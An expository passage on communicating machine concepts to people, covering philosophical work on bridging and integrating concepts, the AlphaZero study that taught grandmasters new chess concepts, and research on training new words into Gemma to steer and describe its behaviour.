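One alternative is bridging, which means finding a human concept that corresponds to the system's closely enough to be useful. The two concepts may be similar, as when two friends think of a third person in slightly different ways but still understand each other when they use her name. They may also only overlap, as when a written description conveys part of what a painting shows. If neither similarity nor overlap helps, we can look for a human concept that plays the same role. For example, "ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, but mistaking one for the other would rarely mislead anyone. A medical assistant builds this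 kind of bridge when it tells a patient that antibiotics won't make her better any sooner, which explains what the diagnosis means for her without explaining the diagnosis itself.

A bridge always leaves something out, and people can't easily tell how much. The other approach, integration, makes the system's concept part of human language. Cappelen and Dever invent the word "gloobish" for whatever an AI picks out when its red light flashes. On one reading, the word means "whatever makes the light flash". That is easy to arrange but gives people very little, just as someone can quote a line of Greek without learning any Greek. On the other reading, "gloobish" means the property itself, and the light only helped to identify it.

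The difference would matter to a hospital with a rule to treat gloobish patients first. If an update changes what makes the light flash, the rule covers different patients on the first reading. On the second, it covers the same patients, and the updated light misclassifies some patients. The hospital presumably wants the second reading, but that is harder to achieve because people normally defer to someone who knows more than they do, and Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether an AI system knows anything in that sense. They also point out that we would need to know what gives the system's outputs their meaning. If regular interaction is enough, people could learn the concept by working with the system, but they might not be able to if meaning depends on shared conventions of trust and truthfulness.

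The philosopher Matti Eklund distinguishes strange predicates from alien languages in *AI and Alien Languages*. He points out that a predicate like "grue" may be strange and very hard to learn, but it still works like any other predicate. He reserves "alien" for languages with a different structure, which might build sentences from something other than names and predicates, or replace sentences with something that is neither true nor false. Eklund thinks these languages are possible, though he sees complications. If the cause of early deaths is only an unfamiliar category, people could in principle learn it from examples. Learning from examples would be much less promising if the system's output had a structure unlike any human sentence.

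### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried teaching people from examples. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, and found and filtered candidates in three steps:

1. They chose positions where AlphaZero disagreed with a slightly weaker version of itself, so that the ideas involved would be ones it had learned late. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations of a game. The researchers looked for a direction *v* along which its preferred continuation scored at least as high as a worse one at every step *t*, that is, *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻, where *z* is the network's activity. They favoured directions that involved few of its units.
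2. They tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves in the relevant positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
3. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Only 17 or 18 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both tests. Many of the others were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the low pass rate doesn't show that most of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable.

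Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then attempted chess puzzles that illustrated the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions before trying new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
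|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts tested, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The grandmasters may just have learned to look for odd moves, which would have helped with any of the puzzles. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they ruled out a similar explanation by also training it on random positions, from which it learned less, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

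Some of what the grandmasters learned seems to have been a new way to use familiar ideas. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then planned to retreat it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the protection around the opposing king, which made a later queen sacrifice possible. Provoking weaknesses and sacrificing the queen are both familiar to chess players, but this grandmaster had not thought of combining them here.

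*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023 preprint) describes a concept that one grandmaster did not learn, which involved gaining space while accepting a loss of material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before being taught the concept, but rejected its move in another puzzle afterwards. The researchers suggest that people and AlphaZero have different priors about which concepts matter in a position. Human players learn early to control the centre, develop their pieces and bring the king to safety, while AlphaZero gives more weight to space and active pieces. If so, the grandmasters already had most of the concepts and needed to rank them differently.

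AlphaZero's ranking of moves may not always suit a human player, though. It assumes that the opponent will play perfectly, and it doesn't favor quick wins. A player who is short on time and facing a tired opponent might do better with a simpler move or a trap. If she asks for "the best move here", an interpreter still has to decide whether she means the best move for AlphaZero or for her.

This kind of teaching also takes a lot of experts' time. The grandmasters studied only three or four concepts each. The researchers chose grandmasters partly because their skill made them likely to succeed. A patient or a delivery driver might learn much less from examples of a medical or routing system's concepts.

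### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned to find moves without having a word for what they had learned, but they would need one to discuss the idea or use it in an instruction. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining words for machine concepts, and for human concepts that machines don't share. Using an existing word can mislead. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network that tracked whether text was positive or negative, and people called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded them that the unit probably differed from the human idea of sentiment.

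The researchers teach a language model a new word by adding it to the model's vocabulary with its own list of numbers. They train only those numbers, using prompts that contain the word, each paired with a better and a worse answer. The rest of the model stays the same, so its behaviour doesn't change when the word isn't used. In one test, Google's Gemma model had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always chose 5 or 7, and had only about a 20% chance of finding the right number in 100 guesses, while random guessing has a 69% chance of finding it in ten. Adding a new word trained to mean varied answers made the model much more likely to succeed.

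They also trained a word for answers that Gemma itself rated highly. When they asked for an "extremely" good answer, Gemma wrote in a rich, effusive style. When they asked for an "extremely not" good one, it refused to give a recipe for tiramisu. People could infer that Gemma gives refusals low ratings. The effect was modest, as Gemma rated the first kind of answer 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second kind 3.2.

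Some object that people can describe any concept with existing words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but compare it to describing a house every time instead of saying "house". Others expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues doubt this because a system that surpasses people is likely to develop more concepts that people lack.

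*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested seven new words for qualities such as flattery, brevity and wrong answers on a later version of Gemma. Using the word closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. The researchers also asked the model to describe what each word meant, then put the description into the prompt in place of the word. These descriptions closed an average of 83% of the gap, although the training examples had included no descriptions.

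A description can work on a model and still mislead people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant "in a single sentence". When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4. Few people would guess that "lack" means "be brief". The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. Their test measures whether a description affects a model in the right way, but not whether it helps a person understand the concept.

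The delivery company would need both kinds of test if it coined a word for a traffic pattern that its planner uses. Suppose it calls streets with that pattern "snaggy" and the manager asks for routes that avoid them. The company could check that the word changes the planner's routes as intended, then show drivers some examples and ask them to pick out snaggy streets they haven't seen before. If the drivers can do this, they can tell the manager when the planner gets a street wrong. Otherwise, she can still use the word, but she has to rely on the planner to identify the streets it covers.
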